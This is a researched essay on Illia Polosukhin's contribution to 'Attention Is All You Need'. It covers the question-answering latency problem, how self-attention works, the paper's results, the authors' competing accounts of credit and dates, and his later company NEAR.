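# Illia Polosukhin and "Attention Is All You Need": his contribution and his later accounts of it

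## The problem at Google and how the Transformer solved it

Illia Polosukhin is a software engineer and one of the eight people who created the Transformer, the neural network architecture behind today's large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which he co-wrote, describes the design. He was the first of the eight to leave Google, according to NBC Chicago (2024), and in 2017 he and Alexander Skidanov founded Near, which began as an AI company and became a blockchain.

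At Google, Polosukhin worked on question answering. His team built systems that read web pages and returned short answers to queries, and some of that work reached the results page of google.com. In *User-Owned AI*, a podcast interview from The Cognitive Revolution, he recalls that the best models of the time were too slow because they read one word at a time. With a batch of articles from the search results, "it'll take forever for them to respond." He calls this one of the motivations for the Transformer. He gave much the same account in March 2024 at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference, where seven of the eight authors shared a stage. According to BlockTempo's Chinese transcript, he said that a model meant to read piles of search results has to read them quickly, and that the existing networks could not.

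### Reading one word at a time

Those networks were recurrent neural networks (RNNs), the best-known form of which is the long short-term memory network (LSTM). An RNN keeps a running summary of the text as a list of numbers, which researchers call the hidden state. It reads the first word and computes a state, combines that state with the second word to get a new one, and continues to the end. The state at word 500 depends on the state at word 499, so the network has to compute them in order. Most neural networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), which get their speed from doing thousands of small calculations at once, and an RNN working through a single text leaves much of that capacity idle.

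Processing a sentence word by word also reduces quality. Polosukhin's co-author Jakob Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, a post on Google's research blog, gave the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river." An RNN has to carry "bank" through every word in between before it reaches "river" and can tell which kind of bank it is. Roughly speaking, the more such steps a decision takes, the harder it is for the network to learn to make it.

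The same chain also limits training. Engineers can run several texts in parallel to keep the chip busy, but the network has to store its intermediate results for every word until its weights are updated, and memory runs out. Noam Shazeer, another co-author, says in The Batch's *AI Transformed* that these stored values limit model size and text length. Uszkoreit complained at the GTC panel, according to BlockTempo's transcript, that Google could produce training data far faster than it could train its best architectures.

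Running several texts side by side helps a search engine much less, because each user's question arrives alone and the user is waiting for the answer. In *Fast Reading Comprehension with ConvNets* (2017), Wu, Lao and colleagues from Cornell and Google took a standard question-answering model built on LSTMs and replaced the LSTMs with convolutions, which combine each word with its neighbours inside a small window and can process all positions at once. With one question at a time, the LSTM version needed 1.58 seconds of GPU time and the convolutional version 0.016 seconds, with practically the same accuracy. A search engine has a fraction of a second for the whole results page, so 1.58 seconds for one passage is far too slow.

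Polosukhin and Uszkoreit had tried to get around the problem before the Transformer existed. In *Coarse-to-Fine Question Answering for Long Documents*, Choi, Polosukhin and colleagues (2016) called running RNNs over long documents "prohibitively slow" and put a quick skimming model in front of the RNN. The skimmer scored each sentence for relevance to the question and passed only the best one or two to the RNN, which then read 35 or 70 words instead of 300. This made the reading stage 3.5 to 6.7 times faster. Accuracy rose from 40.1% to 42.2% on one collection of long Wikipedia articles and fell from 46.7% to 45.8% on a second, which the team had built from Google queries. On the second collection, a selector that always picked a sentence containing the answer would have reached 60%, so the skimmer was often picking the wrong sentence.

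Other people at Google were working on similar workarounds. In *Learning to Skim Text*, Yu, Lee and Le (2017) trained an LSTM to identify and skip irrelevant text, which made it up to six times faster.

The 2016 paper is useful evidence for Polosukhin's version of events because it has his name on it and makes the same complaint a year before the Transformer. Hindsight could easily have changed the recollections he gave on a conference stage years later. *Attention Is All You Need* doesn't mention search engines, and its stated case against recurrence is mostly about training. The search problem therefore looks like what brought Polosukhin to the project, and one of several reasons for it.

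### How self-attention works

The skimming systems still used an RNN but reduced the amount of text it processed. The Transformer replaced the RNN with self-attention, which computes, for each position in a text, a weighted average of information from all positions, with weights that depend on the content.

The text enters as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token is a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the paper's base model). The layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices, whose entries it learns in training, and so produces three new vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query encodes what sort of information would help to interpret this token, the key encodes what sort of information the token can supply to others, and the value is that information. To update one token, the layer then does the following:

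1. It takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The score is high where the query and the key point the same way.
2. It divides each score by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key.
3. It applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1.
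4. It multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

With all the queries stacked into a matrix Q, the keys into K and the values into V, the whole procedure fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Suppose a text has three tokens with keys (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and their values are the single numbers 10, 0 and 20. The token being updated has the query (1,0). Its dot products with the keys are 1, 0 and 1. Dividing by √2 gives 0.71, 0 and 0.71, and the exponentials of these are 2.03, 1 and 2.03, which add up to 5.06. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives weights of about 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40, so the output is 0.40 × 10 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.40 × 20, or about 12. The second token gets about a fifth of the weight even though its key's dot product with the query is 0, because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero.

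Dividing by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in each query and key, keeps the attention scores from growing too large. If those entries behave like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has variance d_k. With the paper's 64 entries, a typical undivided score would be about 8 in size, and softmax on scores that large puts nearly all the weight on one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this leaves almost no gradient, the signal from which the network learns, so they scaled the scores down.

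In Uszkoreit's sentence, the model can give "river" a large weight when it processes "bank", in a single step, however many words separate them. No token's result within a layer depends on another token's result in the same layer, so the GPU can compute them all together as a few large matrix multiplications, which is the kind of work it does best.

Three more parts complete the design:

- **Multi-head attention** runs several smaller attention operations side by side, eight in the base model, each with its own learned matrices. A single average would blur together different kinds of relation between words, and separate heads can track them separately at about the same total cost.
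- **Position encoding** adds a pattern of sine and cosine values to each token's vector. Self-attention has no sense of word order without it, since the weighted average comes out the same however the tokens are shuffled.
- **The encoder-decoder layout** has one stack of six layers that reads the source sentence and another stack of six that writes the translation. The decoder attends to the encoder's output and to the words it has already written, and a mask hides the words still to come.

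### Where the speed comes from

Vaswani and colleagues compared layer types by the amount of arithmetic, the number of steps that must happen one after another, and the longest path information travels between two tokens. In the formulas, n is the number of tokens, d is the width of the vectors, and k is the width of a convolution's window. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the figures for 1,000 tokens and a width of 512 are only rough guides.

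| Layer type | Operations per layer | With n = 1,000 and d = 512 | Sequential steps | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n² · d | 512 million | 1 | 1 |
| Recurrent | n · d² | 262 million | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Convolutional (k = 3) | k · n · d² | 786 million | 1 | about 7 |

For a sequence of a thousand tokens, self-attention does about twice as much arithmetic as recurrence. It is still faster because it can do the arithmetic in parallel, while a recurrent layer has to go through a thousand steps in order.

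Self-attention needs less arithmetic than recurrence when the text has fewer tokens than the vectors have entries, as is usual in translation. For a sentence of 50 tokens, the same formulas give 1.3 million operations for self-attention and 13 million for recurrence. But the search problem involved longer text. The Wikipedia pages in the collection that Choi and colleagues built from Google queries averaged 5,962 tokens, and at that length self-attention needs nearly twelve times the arithmetic of recurrence. Its memory use also grows with the square of the length. Wu and colleagues argued in 2017 that this ruled out attention-only models for most real documents, including Wikipedia pages, so they preferred convolutions.

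This was a fair objection to the design as published. The Transformer removed the waiting that Polosukhin's team had complained about, but it created a different problem with long documents, which was the amount of computation they required. "Attention Is All You Need" suggested restricting each token to a neighbourhood of r others, which cuts the computation but lengthens the path between distant tokens, and left the idea for future work. Aidan Gomez, another co-author, was still telling VentureBeat in March 2024 that very long contexts become expensive.

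The Transformer processes its input in parallel but writes its output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. This slows the model in use but hardly matters in training, where the correct translation is already known and the model can learn from every position at once. Vaswani and colleagues listed making generation less sequential among their goals for later research. The design still suited Polosukhin's problem, because a question-answering system reads thousands of words and writes a handful.

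At the GTC panel, according to NVIDIA, Shazeer compared RNNs to steam engines and the Transformer to internal combustion. He said the industrial revolution could have run on steam, but internal combustion made everything go much better. By this comparison, RNNs could have done the job, but painfully.

### The translation experiments

Polosukhin and his co-authors tested the Transformer on translation, and no experiment in the paper measures how fast it answers questions about search results. They used WMT 2014, a standard public benchmark, with about 4.5 million sentence pairs for English to German and 36 million for English to French. They trained the models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. Training took 12 hours for the base model, which has 65 million parameters (the numbers a network learns), and 3.5 days for the big model, which has 213 million.

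BLEU scores a translation by its overlap with human reference translations, and higher is better. On English to German, the big model scored 28.4. The best earlier result was 26.36, from an ensemble, a group of models that translate jointly. Even the base model scored 27.3. Its training took an estimated 3.3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the strongest single convolutional model had used and a small fraction of what the ensembles had used. The estimate is approximate because it multiplies training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each, but the gap to the ensembles is too wide for that to matter.

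The English-to-French result is less clear-cut because the score differs between versions of the paper. The text that Vaswani and colleagues published in the conference proceedings gives 41.0. A later revision, posted online, gives 41.8 in its abstract and results table but still has 41.0 in one sentence of the body. (The abstract in the proceedings' online record gives 41.1 for French and 27.5 for German.) The difference is small but changes the ranking. Both 41.0 and 41.8 beat every earlier single model, but only 41.8 beats the best ensemble, which scored 41.29. The base model scored only 38.1 on this pair, below several older systems. The claim of better quality for less computing is therefore strongest for German, and for French it depends on the big model.

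The researchers also tested variants of the base model to see which parts mattered, scoring each on a separate set of English-German sentences. The full base model scored 25.8. It scored 24.9 with one attention head instead of eight and 25.4 with 32, so more heads helped only up to a point. Cutting the stacks from six layers to two lowered the score more, to 23.7. Replacing the sine and cosine patterns with learned position vectors made almost no difference.

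The later revision includes one test outside translation, on constituency parsing, which means splitting a sentence into its nested phrases. A four-layer Transformer, trained on only about 40,000 sentences with little tuning, scored 91.3 on the standard accuracy measure, just under the 91.7 of the best specialised parser trained on the same data. Encoder-decoder RNNs had done badly with so few examples, and an earlier one had scored 88.3.

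## What Polosukhin did on the paper

The best evidence of who did what on *Attention Is All You Need* is a footnote on its first page. Vaswani and colleagues wrote it in 2017, before the paper was famous, and all eight authors put their names to it. Its only mention of Polosukhin is "Ashish, with Illia, designed and implemented the first Transformer models." The rest of that sentence credits only Ashish Vaswani with crucial involvement in every aspect of the work, since its verb, "has been", is singular. Polosukhin is the only author who is not the subject of a sentence, either alone or with a colleague.

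### The division of credit

| Author | Credit in the footnote |
|---|---|
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Proposed replacing RNNs with self-attention and started the effort to test the idea |
| Ashish Vaswani | Designed and built the first Transformer models with Polosukhin; took part in every aspect of the work |
| Illia Polosukhin | Designed and built the first Transformer models with Vaswani |
| Noam Shazeer | Proposed scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and the position encoding; took part in nearly every detail |
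| Niki Parmar | Designed, built, tuned and evaluated countless variants, in the original code and in its replacement |
| Llion Jones | Tried new variants; was responsible for the initial code, efficient inference and visualisations |
| Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez | Designed and built parts of tensor2tensor, the software library that replaced the initial code, improved the results and sped up the research |

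The idea of dropping recurrence was therefore Uszkoreit's. He described his main contribution the same way in a 2024 interview with Ars Technica, excerpted in Climateerinvest's *While Google Slept* (2024). Polosukhin also credits him with the suggestion, so their accounts seem to agree on this point.

In the published design, the scaling of the attention scores, the multiple heads, and the sine and cosine patterns for word order came from Shazeer. Polosukhin and Vaswani presumably built something like the design without these parts, a stack of plain self-attention layers, although the footnote gives no details. They would have needed another way to mark word order, most likely position vectors that the network learns in training.

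In the paper, Vaswani and colleagues reported no test without the scaling, but their tests of other variants show that a Transformer could work with a single attention head or with learned position vectors. However, removing one part from a well-tuned system does not reliably show what mattered while people were still trying to get the system to work.

Probably little of Polosukhin's own code lasted. Jones was responsible for the team's initial code, and Kaiser and Gomez then replaced it with tensor2tensor. The footnote doesn't settle whether Polosukhin's first prototype went into Jones's code or came before it.

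In machine learning, the first name on a paper usually belongs to the person who did the most work, and the last often belongs to the senior researcher. In "Attention Is All You Need", however, an asterisk after every name points to a footnote that includes the words "Equal contribution. Listing order is random." Polosukhin's place at the end of the list and Vaswani's at the start therefore don't indicate their contributions or seniority. NVIDIA still calls Vaswani the lead author, as does Advisor Perspectives' *AI Superstars That Google Lost* (2023), a syndicated Bloomberg column. That may be a fair description of his role, but it can't be inferred from the order of names.

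The footnote that says "equal contribution" also describes two of the eight co-authors as involved in nearly everything, so the phrase can't mean that all eight did the same amount. It makes more sense as an agreement not to rank one another. It entitles Polosukhin to call himself a full co-author, but it doesn't show how much of the work he did.

### The lunch and the prototype

The evidence for how the project began is mostly later recollections. Polosukhin's account starts with his question-answering team, whose models were slow. He said at GTC that this was a problem because Google has "very low latency requirements" (quoted in NEAR's recap, 2024), meaning that its systems must answer users' requests very quickly.

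Over lunch in 2016, Polosukhin complained to Uszkoreit about the problem, and Uszkoreit suggested self-attention, according to Steven Levy's *8 Google Employees Invented Modern AI* (WIRED, 2024). The two already worked together and were co-authors of that year's skimming system for long documents. According to CNBC's profile, which NBC Chicago republished, Polosukhin then went back to his desk and built "what may have been the very first transformer." *Illia Polosukhin On Inventing The Tech Behind Generative AI At Google* (2024), Recall's summary of CNBC's video interview, adds that he built the prototype quickly and that later development started from it.

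Vaswani, who worked at Google Brain, one of the company's AI research groups, joined them. According to Levy, the three men wrote a design document titled "Transformers: Iterative Self-Attention and Processing for Various Tasks".

The word "iterative" fits Uszkoreit's later explanation of the idea in *The AI Pioneer Developing New Kinds of Medicine*, a 2025 episode of the podcast What's Your Problem. He wanted to process all the words of a sentence at once, more simply than an RNN does, and to repeat this five or six times. His example was a frog that didn't cross the road "because it was too tired." On an early pass, the model might copy information from both "frog" and "road" into its representation of "it". On a later pass, "tired" makes "frog" the likelier reading. In the published model, these passes became the six layers of each stack.

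### Self-attention before the lunch

Uszkoreit could suggest self-attention over lunch because he had been working on it for some time. He told Ars Technica that his team at Google had pushed attention models for years before the paper, and that many other people were doing the same. He also warned against treating one paper as the start of everything, a tendency he attributed to people's fondness for stories.

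The publication record supports him. Jakob Uszkoreit's Google Research staff page lists *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (2016), which he wrote with Ankur Parikh, Oscar Täckström and Dipanjan Das. Their system judged whether one sentence follows from another. It used attention and ordinary feedforward layers instead of a recurrent network, and it matched or beat LSTM systems with roughly a tenth as many parameters. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues cited this work as one of the few uses of attention without recurrence. They also listed earlier uses of self-attention in reading comprehension, summarisation and sentence representation.

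Judging a pair of sentences requires a much simpler output than translation does, though, because the system picks one of a few labels instead of producing a whole sentence in the right order. *Attention Is All You Need* therefore claims only that, to its authors' knowledge, the Transformer was the first model to turn one sequence into another using self-attention alone, without RNNs or convolution.

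Many people at Google doubted that this would work. Uszkoreit drew the architecture on whiteboards around the office and often met with disbelief, according to the Bloomberg column. Jones recalled that taking the recurrence out of a recurrent network "sounded mad".

Uszkoreit gives Polosukhin a kind of credit that is missing from the footnote. On What's Your Problem, he said that Polosukhin managed a good part of his organisation and had decided to leave Google, but had to wait for his co-founder. Polosukhin handed his team to another manager and then had a few months with Google's computers, interesting colleagues and, in Uszkoreit's words, "nothing to lose". Uszkoreit called this one of the catalysts of the project, and thought Polosukhin's attitude made people who joined early work harder on it.

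Uszkoreit was speaking eight years later, and his story about a man with nothing to lose may well have become more dramatic with retelling. But he had little reason to inflate a colleague's part at the expense of his own idea. The Bloomberg column, published two years before he spoke, also connected Polosukhin's coming departure with his appetite for risk. Polosukhin's willingness to start seems likely to have mattered, perhaps as much as the code he wrote.

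### Where the accounts differ

The Financial Times history of the paper, *Transformers*, begins with a hallway conversation rather than the lunch. In early 2017, Vaswani and Uszkoreit were discussing how to improve machine translation when Shazeer overheard them and offered to help. The two accounts are compatible, because the newspaper also says that Vaswani and Uszkoreit had already been working on self-attention with Polosukhin, and that the three had tried early prototypes on English-German translation. The hallway conversation explains how Shazeer got involved.

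Accounts differ on the date of the lunch. Levy puts it in 2016, with Polosukhin and Uszkoreit at the table. The Bloomberg column puts it in 2017, with Vaswani there too and five months of experiments afterward. These may have been two separate lunches, but the project seems unlikely to have started in 2017. The team posted the paper on June 12 of that year, so a five-month project would have started in mid-January. The prototype, the design document and the first translation tests would then all have had to fit into the weeks before Shazeer joined and Polosukhin left. Uszkoreit also remembers many months passing before the model showed serious promise.

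According to the Financial Times, Polosukhin compared self-attention to the alien language in *Arrival*, in which a single symbol expresses a whole sentence. The film had only just come out, in November 2016, which is another small sign that the work was under way by that winter.

The accounts also differ on whether the purpose was search or translation. In Levy's version, the lunch conversation was about search, and Polosukhin said the same at GTC. In the Bloomberg column, the three men discuss translation, and the column quotes Polosukhin on how bad Google's Chinese-to-Russian output was. Most likely, each man had his own problem to solve. Polosukhin needed faster reading for question answering, while translation offered public test sets and published scores to beat. The team was testing on translation by the time of the prototypes that the Financial Times describes.

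CNBC's line about the very first Transformer is harder to reconcile with the footnote, which credits the first models jointly to Vaswani and Polosukhin, with Vaswani named first. CNBC hedged the line with "may have been", and its article rests on an interview with Polosukhin. Both accounts can be true if Polosukhin built a rough prototype alone and then developed proper models with Vaswani, which is the order of events in Levy's account. If CNBC meant that Polosukhin built the first Transformer models by himself, its line conflicts with a statement that he and seven colleagues signed in 2017, and the signed statement deserves more weight.

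### When he left Google

The date of Polosukhin's departure limits which parts of the work he could have done. Levy writes that he left in early 2017, before the team wrote the paper. The Financial Times also reports that he left "early on, in 2017". Polosukhin has said that he left right after the work. NEAR's recap of the GTC panel places his departure after the paper's publication.

Some of this confusion comes from the paper having two publication dates. The team posted it online in June 2017 and presented it at the NeurIPS conference in December. CNBC wrote that Polosukhin had left by the time the paper came out at the end of 2017, which fits a departure in almost any month of that year. In its description of the video interview, which CNBC Africa (2024) carries, CNBC said he left before publication but gave no month.

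The conference version of "Attention Is All You Need" shows that Polosukhin had left Google before it was final. It gives a personal Gmail address for him and a footnote that reads "Work performed while at Google Research." Six of the other authors have Google addresses, and Gomez, who had been an intern, has one from the University of Toronto.

Polosukhin's own phrase fits Levy's date if by "the work" he means his part of it. NEAR's order of events doesn't fit that date, but it appears only in a passing clause of a promotional post about something else. Early 2017 is therefore the best-supported date for his exit, although the exact month remains uncertain. He kept his ties with the group, and a photograph by Uszkoreit shows him with Kaiser at the poster session in December.

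### How far the first models got

According to Levy, the model had matched LSTM translation systems before Shazeer joined but had got no further. This is the most useful fact for judging the early work, because it shows both what that work achieved and where it fell short.

Matching LSTM systems was already a substantial result. Researchers had spent years improving LSTMs, and most assumed that a translation system needed recurrence. The new design showed that this assumption was wrong. But a model that only matches existing ones, on a task where they already work, gives most engineers little reason to switch.

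Levy gives no scores for this stage, so the later improvement can only be estimated roughly. In the paper's English-German comparison, the two single LSTM-based models scored 24.6 and 26.0 BLEU, and the published Transformers scored 27.3 and 28.4. If "level" meant matching those LSTM-based models on that test, the later work added roughly one to four points.

The team improved the model partly by simplifying it. According to the Financial Times, Shazeer found that it did better without the extra features they had tried to add. Jones said at GTC that they had started removing parts "just to see how much worse it would get", and the model improved. The published design therefore included Shazeer's additions but was simpler in some respects than what came before it.

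Much of the rest was engineering, including Parmar's tuning and the new library by Kaiser and Gomez. Uszkoreit told the Financial Times that making a model run well on real chips takes "a giant bag of black magic tricks", and the newspaper credits Shazeer with most of them. On What's Your Problem, Uszkoreit recalled that the model first beat every other single model on one language pair, and later won on several with about a tenth of the computing. By the time of the conference, he said, one GPU could do what had taken eight.

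Polosukhin left in early 2017, so he probably had little to do with this last stretch, and no account credits him with any part of it. He may have overlapped briefly with Shazeer, who arrived around the same time.

### What "first Transformer" can mean

Whether Polosukhin built the first Transformer depends on how the term is defined. If it covers any language model without recurrence, neither he nor Vaswani was first, because Uszkoreit and his co-authors had published one in 2016 and researchers had also built translation systems from convolutions.

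No single person built the published design. Uszkoreit made the proposal, Shazeer contributed several of the main components, and Vaswani worked on all of it. Parmar, Jones, Kaiser and Gomez did much of the building and testing that produced the reported results. Polosukhin contributed to the design early on.

The claim is strongest for the first working prototype of a network that the team itself called a Transformer. According to Levy, the name was already in the design document that Polosukhin wrote with Uszkoreit and Vaswani before Shazeer arrived. "Attention Is All You Need" also calls what Polosukhin and Vaswani built the "first Transformer models" in a footnote, so the team evidently thought those early versions deserved the name.

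The Financial Times reports that the authors all remember starting as three separate groups, each working on some aspect of self-attention, before they joined forces. Another group could therefore have had a similar model running at about the same time. The footnote makes this less likely, since it names only Vaswani and Polosukhin for the first models and members of all three groups signed it. The evidence that Polosukhin had earlier built a prototype alone after a lunch is mostly his own word. His claim is plausible and fits Uszkoreit's account of those months, but no public code or dated document from 2016 confirms it.

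## What the authors expected and what followed

The Transformer's authors could have expected it to beat RNNs, to work on problems other than translation, or to become the basis of general AI. There is a good case that they foresaw the first and a fairly good case that they foresaw the second. They disagreed about general AI, and Polosukhin seems to have been too optimistic about the field while underestimating the Transformer.

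### Beating RNNs and moving beyond translation

In the Stack Overflow Podcast episode *Attention isn't all we need; we need ownership too*, recorded about eight years after the paper, Polosukhin says that even his first prototype was "getting some signal", but that matching the best systems took many more experiments. Uszkoreit went further, telling Levy he had suspected that self-attention alone could outperform RNNs. Mat Kelcey, the colleague who first told Jones about self-attention, doubted the project would work and now calls that the biggest wrong prediction of his life. Hindsight matters little here, because the team had the translation scores by the conference deadline in May 2017.

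There is also written evidence that the authors wanted to go beyond translation. The early design document had "Various Tasks" in its title. In its conclusion, *Attention Is All You Need* describes plans to apply the model to images, audio and video. Uszkoreit told Levy that they obsessed over that passage because they understood that the work might be "quite a big deal". Vaswani recalled telling Gomez, one night at the office before the deadline, that the work would go beyond translation. Vaswani had a hunch that speech, audio and vision would all end up using a single architecture.

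The team planned to try the model on images. In BlockTempo's transcript of the 2024 GTC panel, Jones says they were trying to build something very general, but that he doesn't think they predicted how well it would handle images. (The transcript seems to run several speakers together at this point, so the remark may not be his.) The model can be applied to an image simply by cutting the image into patches and treating each patch as a token.

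In an interview with The Batch, given after GPT-3 but before ChatGPT, Shazeer said he had been "very pleasantly surprised" by transfer learning, the practice of training one large model once, at great expense, and then adapting it cheaply to many tasks. He dated it to BERT, a Transformer that Google introduced in 2018. "Attention Is All You Need" had promised only an architecture that suits many tasks, which is much less than a single trained model that can do them all.

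Polosukhin doesn't claim to have foreseen this either. He remembers Uszkoreit's lunchtime proposal as general from the start, a model that would read a whole document at once and then answer, translate "or whatever the problem is". But he credits OpenAI with the hard work of getting from basic translation to a model with broad understanding.

### Expecting general AI

In September 2025, Polosukhin told The Neuron, an AI newsletter, that the authors saw the Transformer as a large step but not the decisive one, and that he had expected today's pace of progress back in 2017 or 2018. That month he also told The Cognitive Revolution that in 2017 he expected what the industry saw in 2022 and 2023. On The Stack Overflow Podcast he called progress "slower than expected".

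Polosukhin expected such fast progress but underrated the invention that produced it, apparently because he thought the Transformer would be one in a series of breakthroughs. He says that he and his colleagues came up with new architectures at every lunch, and that he is surprised nothing dramatically different has come along since.

According to Levy, Kaiser recalls that around the time of publication Shazeer proposed that Google abandon its search index and train a huge Transformer instead, an idea even Kaiser thought was ridiculous.

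These accounts are all from memory, and people tend to remember their old beliefs as closer to what later happened than they were. Most of the authors have also founded companies, and a reputation for foresight helps with investors. I'd therefore give more weight to their admissions of surprise or error, such as Kaiser's, than to their claims of foresight.

At least one person at Google saw the commercial threat early. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, quotes a 2018 internal email in which Eric Lehman wrote that, as BERT had shown, learning from raw text could largely replace huge amounts of user feedback, which "could have heavy implications for Google." Lehman wasn't one of the paper's authors, so his email isn't evidence of what they believed. The best evidence of what Polosukhin believed is what he did after he left Google.

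### NEAR's early bet on code

Polosukhin and Skidanov started their company to build models that write programs from plain-language descriptions. According to NEAR's short history, their slogan was "Singularity is NEAR!", a pun on the idea of runaway machine intelligence. Their goal was unusual at the time. Benoit Schillings of Google DeepMind began a similar project at Google X in 2018. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), he recalls struggling to interest colleagues, who asked why anyone would need machine learning to write code.

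Polosukhin and Skidanov (2018), in *Neural Program Search*, described an early version of the technology. Their system worked from a short description and a few examples of inputs and correct outputs, and wrote programs in a small language modelled on Lisp:

1. An RNN read the description.
2. A second recurrent network built the program as a tree, estimating how likely each possible symbol was for the next empty place.
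3. A search procedure kept a list of the most probable unfinished programs and always extended the likeliest one.
4. The system ran each finished program on three sample tests and returned the first program that passed. Seven more tests, which the search hadn't used, then checked the answer.

The two founders made the training data by automatically varying and combining several dozen homework problems into about 79,000 tasks. A typical program had 24 symbols. They acknowledged that a model trained on so few underlying problems was unlikely to work on new types of algorithm.

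Eight months after "Attention Is All You Need", Polosukhin published a language system built on RNNs and compared it with an older attention model of the kind the Transformer had beaten. He says on The Stack Overflow Podcast that he left Google to "leverage this technology" for writing code, but this first published system didn't use it. There may have been good practical reasons, since the network was tiny and a decoder that builds trees suits programs. Still, the choice supports his statement that he didn't regard the Transformer as the decisive step.

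NEAR needed human help to get beyond homework exercises. *NAPS* (Zavershynskyi and colleagues, 2018) presented a collection of expert programmers' solutions to difficult problems, with problem statements that crowd workers had rewritten so that the models of the day could handle them. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021) lists *NAPS* among datasets that draw on programming competitions. By then researchers were testing models on general-purpose programming languages, which NEAR's first system had avoided.

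Polosukhin told The Cognitive Revolution that NEAR had probably needed 10 to 100 times as much computing power as it had. This looks like an underestimate. Training the base Transformer took about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, while Shazeer puts the figure for GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³, roughly 90,000 times as many. If NEAR could have used ten times as much computation as the base model's training took, a hundredfold increase would still have given it only about one-ninetieth of what GPT-3 took.

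To make up for their lack of computing power, NEAR's founders sought more data from contributors, mostly computer science students in developing countries who earned a few dollars a day. Paying them was difficult because students in China had no bank accounts, Ukrainian law required recipients to sell half of any dollars they received, and PayPal didn't work in some countries. The founders looked for a blockchain that could handle many tiny payments, found none that was cheap and fast enough, and decided to build one. According to NEAR's longer company history, they thought it would take six months. The network launched in October 2020.

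Polosukhin therefore acted on his expectation of rapid progress. He was right about what AI would be able to do, but he was about five years too early, which is a serious error for a start-up.

### Why OpenAI released a chatbot first

Google was using the Transformer in Google Translate by 2018, according to Polosukhin, but OpenAI was first to reach a mass audience, with ChatGPT in November 2022. He told CNBC, in the article that NBC Chicago republished, that OpenAI "had very little to lose", while an inappropriate answer from a public company's chatbot would have been in the news. He also mentioned Google's many internal processes, and said it made no sense for a company of that size to launch anything short of "a $1 billion idea".

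Uszkoreit is more critical of Google. He told Levy that the company could realistically have had a model like GPT-3, or even GPT-3.5, in 2019 or 2020, and that the real question is why it did nothing with what it had seen. He called the answer "tricky". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented the delay to Levy as an advantage, because Google could do more "after people had seen how it works".

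Polosukhin had left Google years earlier, but evidence from before ChatGPT supports his explanation. Fortune (2023) carried an Associated Press story in which Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, said it wouldn't be responsible for the company to let people mass-produce AI text without controls. He said this four weeks before ChatGPT came out, so he wasn't making excuses for losing. Pichai spoke afterwards, when he had an obvious reason to call the delay sensible.

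Google seems to have held back from releasing a chatbot both to protect its reputation and because too few people there thought one was worth the risk. Mustafa Suleyman, who worked at Google before he ran Microsoft's AI division, said on a podcast covered by Windows Central that LaMDA, an unreleased Google chatbot, was "genuinely ChatGPT before ChatGPT". He estimated that about half the people at Google were "brutal skeptics".

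### Code and creators at the GTC panel

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, hosted the GTC panel on 20 March 2024. NVIDIA's *Transforming AI* (2024), the official page for the recording, lists all eight authors, but VentureBeat reported that Parmar couldn't attend. Nvidia's written account is the most reliable source for the English wording, though it quotes only a few remarks. BlockTempo's transcript is much longer but poorly translated.

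After Shazeer compared the Transformer to the internal combustion engine, Polosukhin added, according to NVIDIA, "Now we're just waiting for the fusion."

Polosukhin also returned to the idea behind his company. In NEAR's recap, he says that "the most direct way is to teach machines to code", so that everyone can create software. BlockTempo's transcript has almost the same remark, so NEAR probably didn't invent it for publicity.

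This has held up well. In a conversation transcribed by the Milken Institute (2026), Huang, who sells the chips that such systems run on, called Anthropic's Claude Code the first agentic system to do "really productive work like software coding", and said that coding was a good place to start. Decrypt (October 2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

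Machines have therefore learned to code, as Polosukhin hoped. He also hoped that everyone could make software, but the Google DeepMind figures are weaker evidence about that because they cover professional engineers working on a demanding codebase. Someone who wants a simple app for personal use may need much less expert help.

Polosukhin's other theme was money. According to NEAR, he said that "the way we're rewarding creators right now is broken" and that the only way to fix it was programmable money, meaning payments that software makes automatically under agreed rules. BlockTempo's version of this passage is too garbled to confirm the wording. The claim is also too strong, and Polosukhin has a commercial interest in it because his company sells a blockchain. A blockchain may make it cheap to split a payment among thousands of people, but it doesn't determine whose work contributed to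 an AI's output or get the AI company to pay.

### Adaptive computation

A standard Transformer does about the same amount of work for each token it produces, however easy the question. The panel's example was 2 + 2, and Nvidia attributes to the whole group the view that a calculator should handle it rather than a trillion-parameter model. But in BlockTempo's transcript, Polosukhin gives the example and adds that adaptive computation, using more computing on hard problems and less on easy ones, has to come next. Uszkoreit made the same general point.

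Shazeer was less worried about waste. He argued that models were still too small and too cheap, at about a dollar per million tokens, a hundredth of the price of reading a paperback. The transcript gives his cost of computing as "10 to 18 dollars" per operation, which must be a mistranslation of 10⁻¹⁸ dollars, because a trillion operations per token would then cost a dollar per million tokens.

By the same figures, answering 2 + 2 costs very little. Shazeer's rule of thumb is that a model performs about two operations per parameter for each word, so a trillion-parameter model needs about two trillion operations to write "4". At 10⁻¹⁸ dollars each, they cost two ten-thousandths of a cent. This is absurdly wasteful compared with a calculator, but the waste only matters at enormous scale. Using too little computation on a hard problem is a worse mistake, because the user gets a wrong answer.

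Developers have since made most progress on hard problems. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o-series, write out intermediate steps before they answer, usually more for harder problems. Many also have an effort setting. Each extra token requires another pass through the network, so a model can use thousands of times more computation on a proof than on a sum. Polosukhin seems to have been thinking along these lines at GTC. In BlockTempo's transcript, he talks about problems that a model could solve in five steps instead of six, and others that need more.

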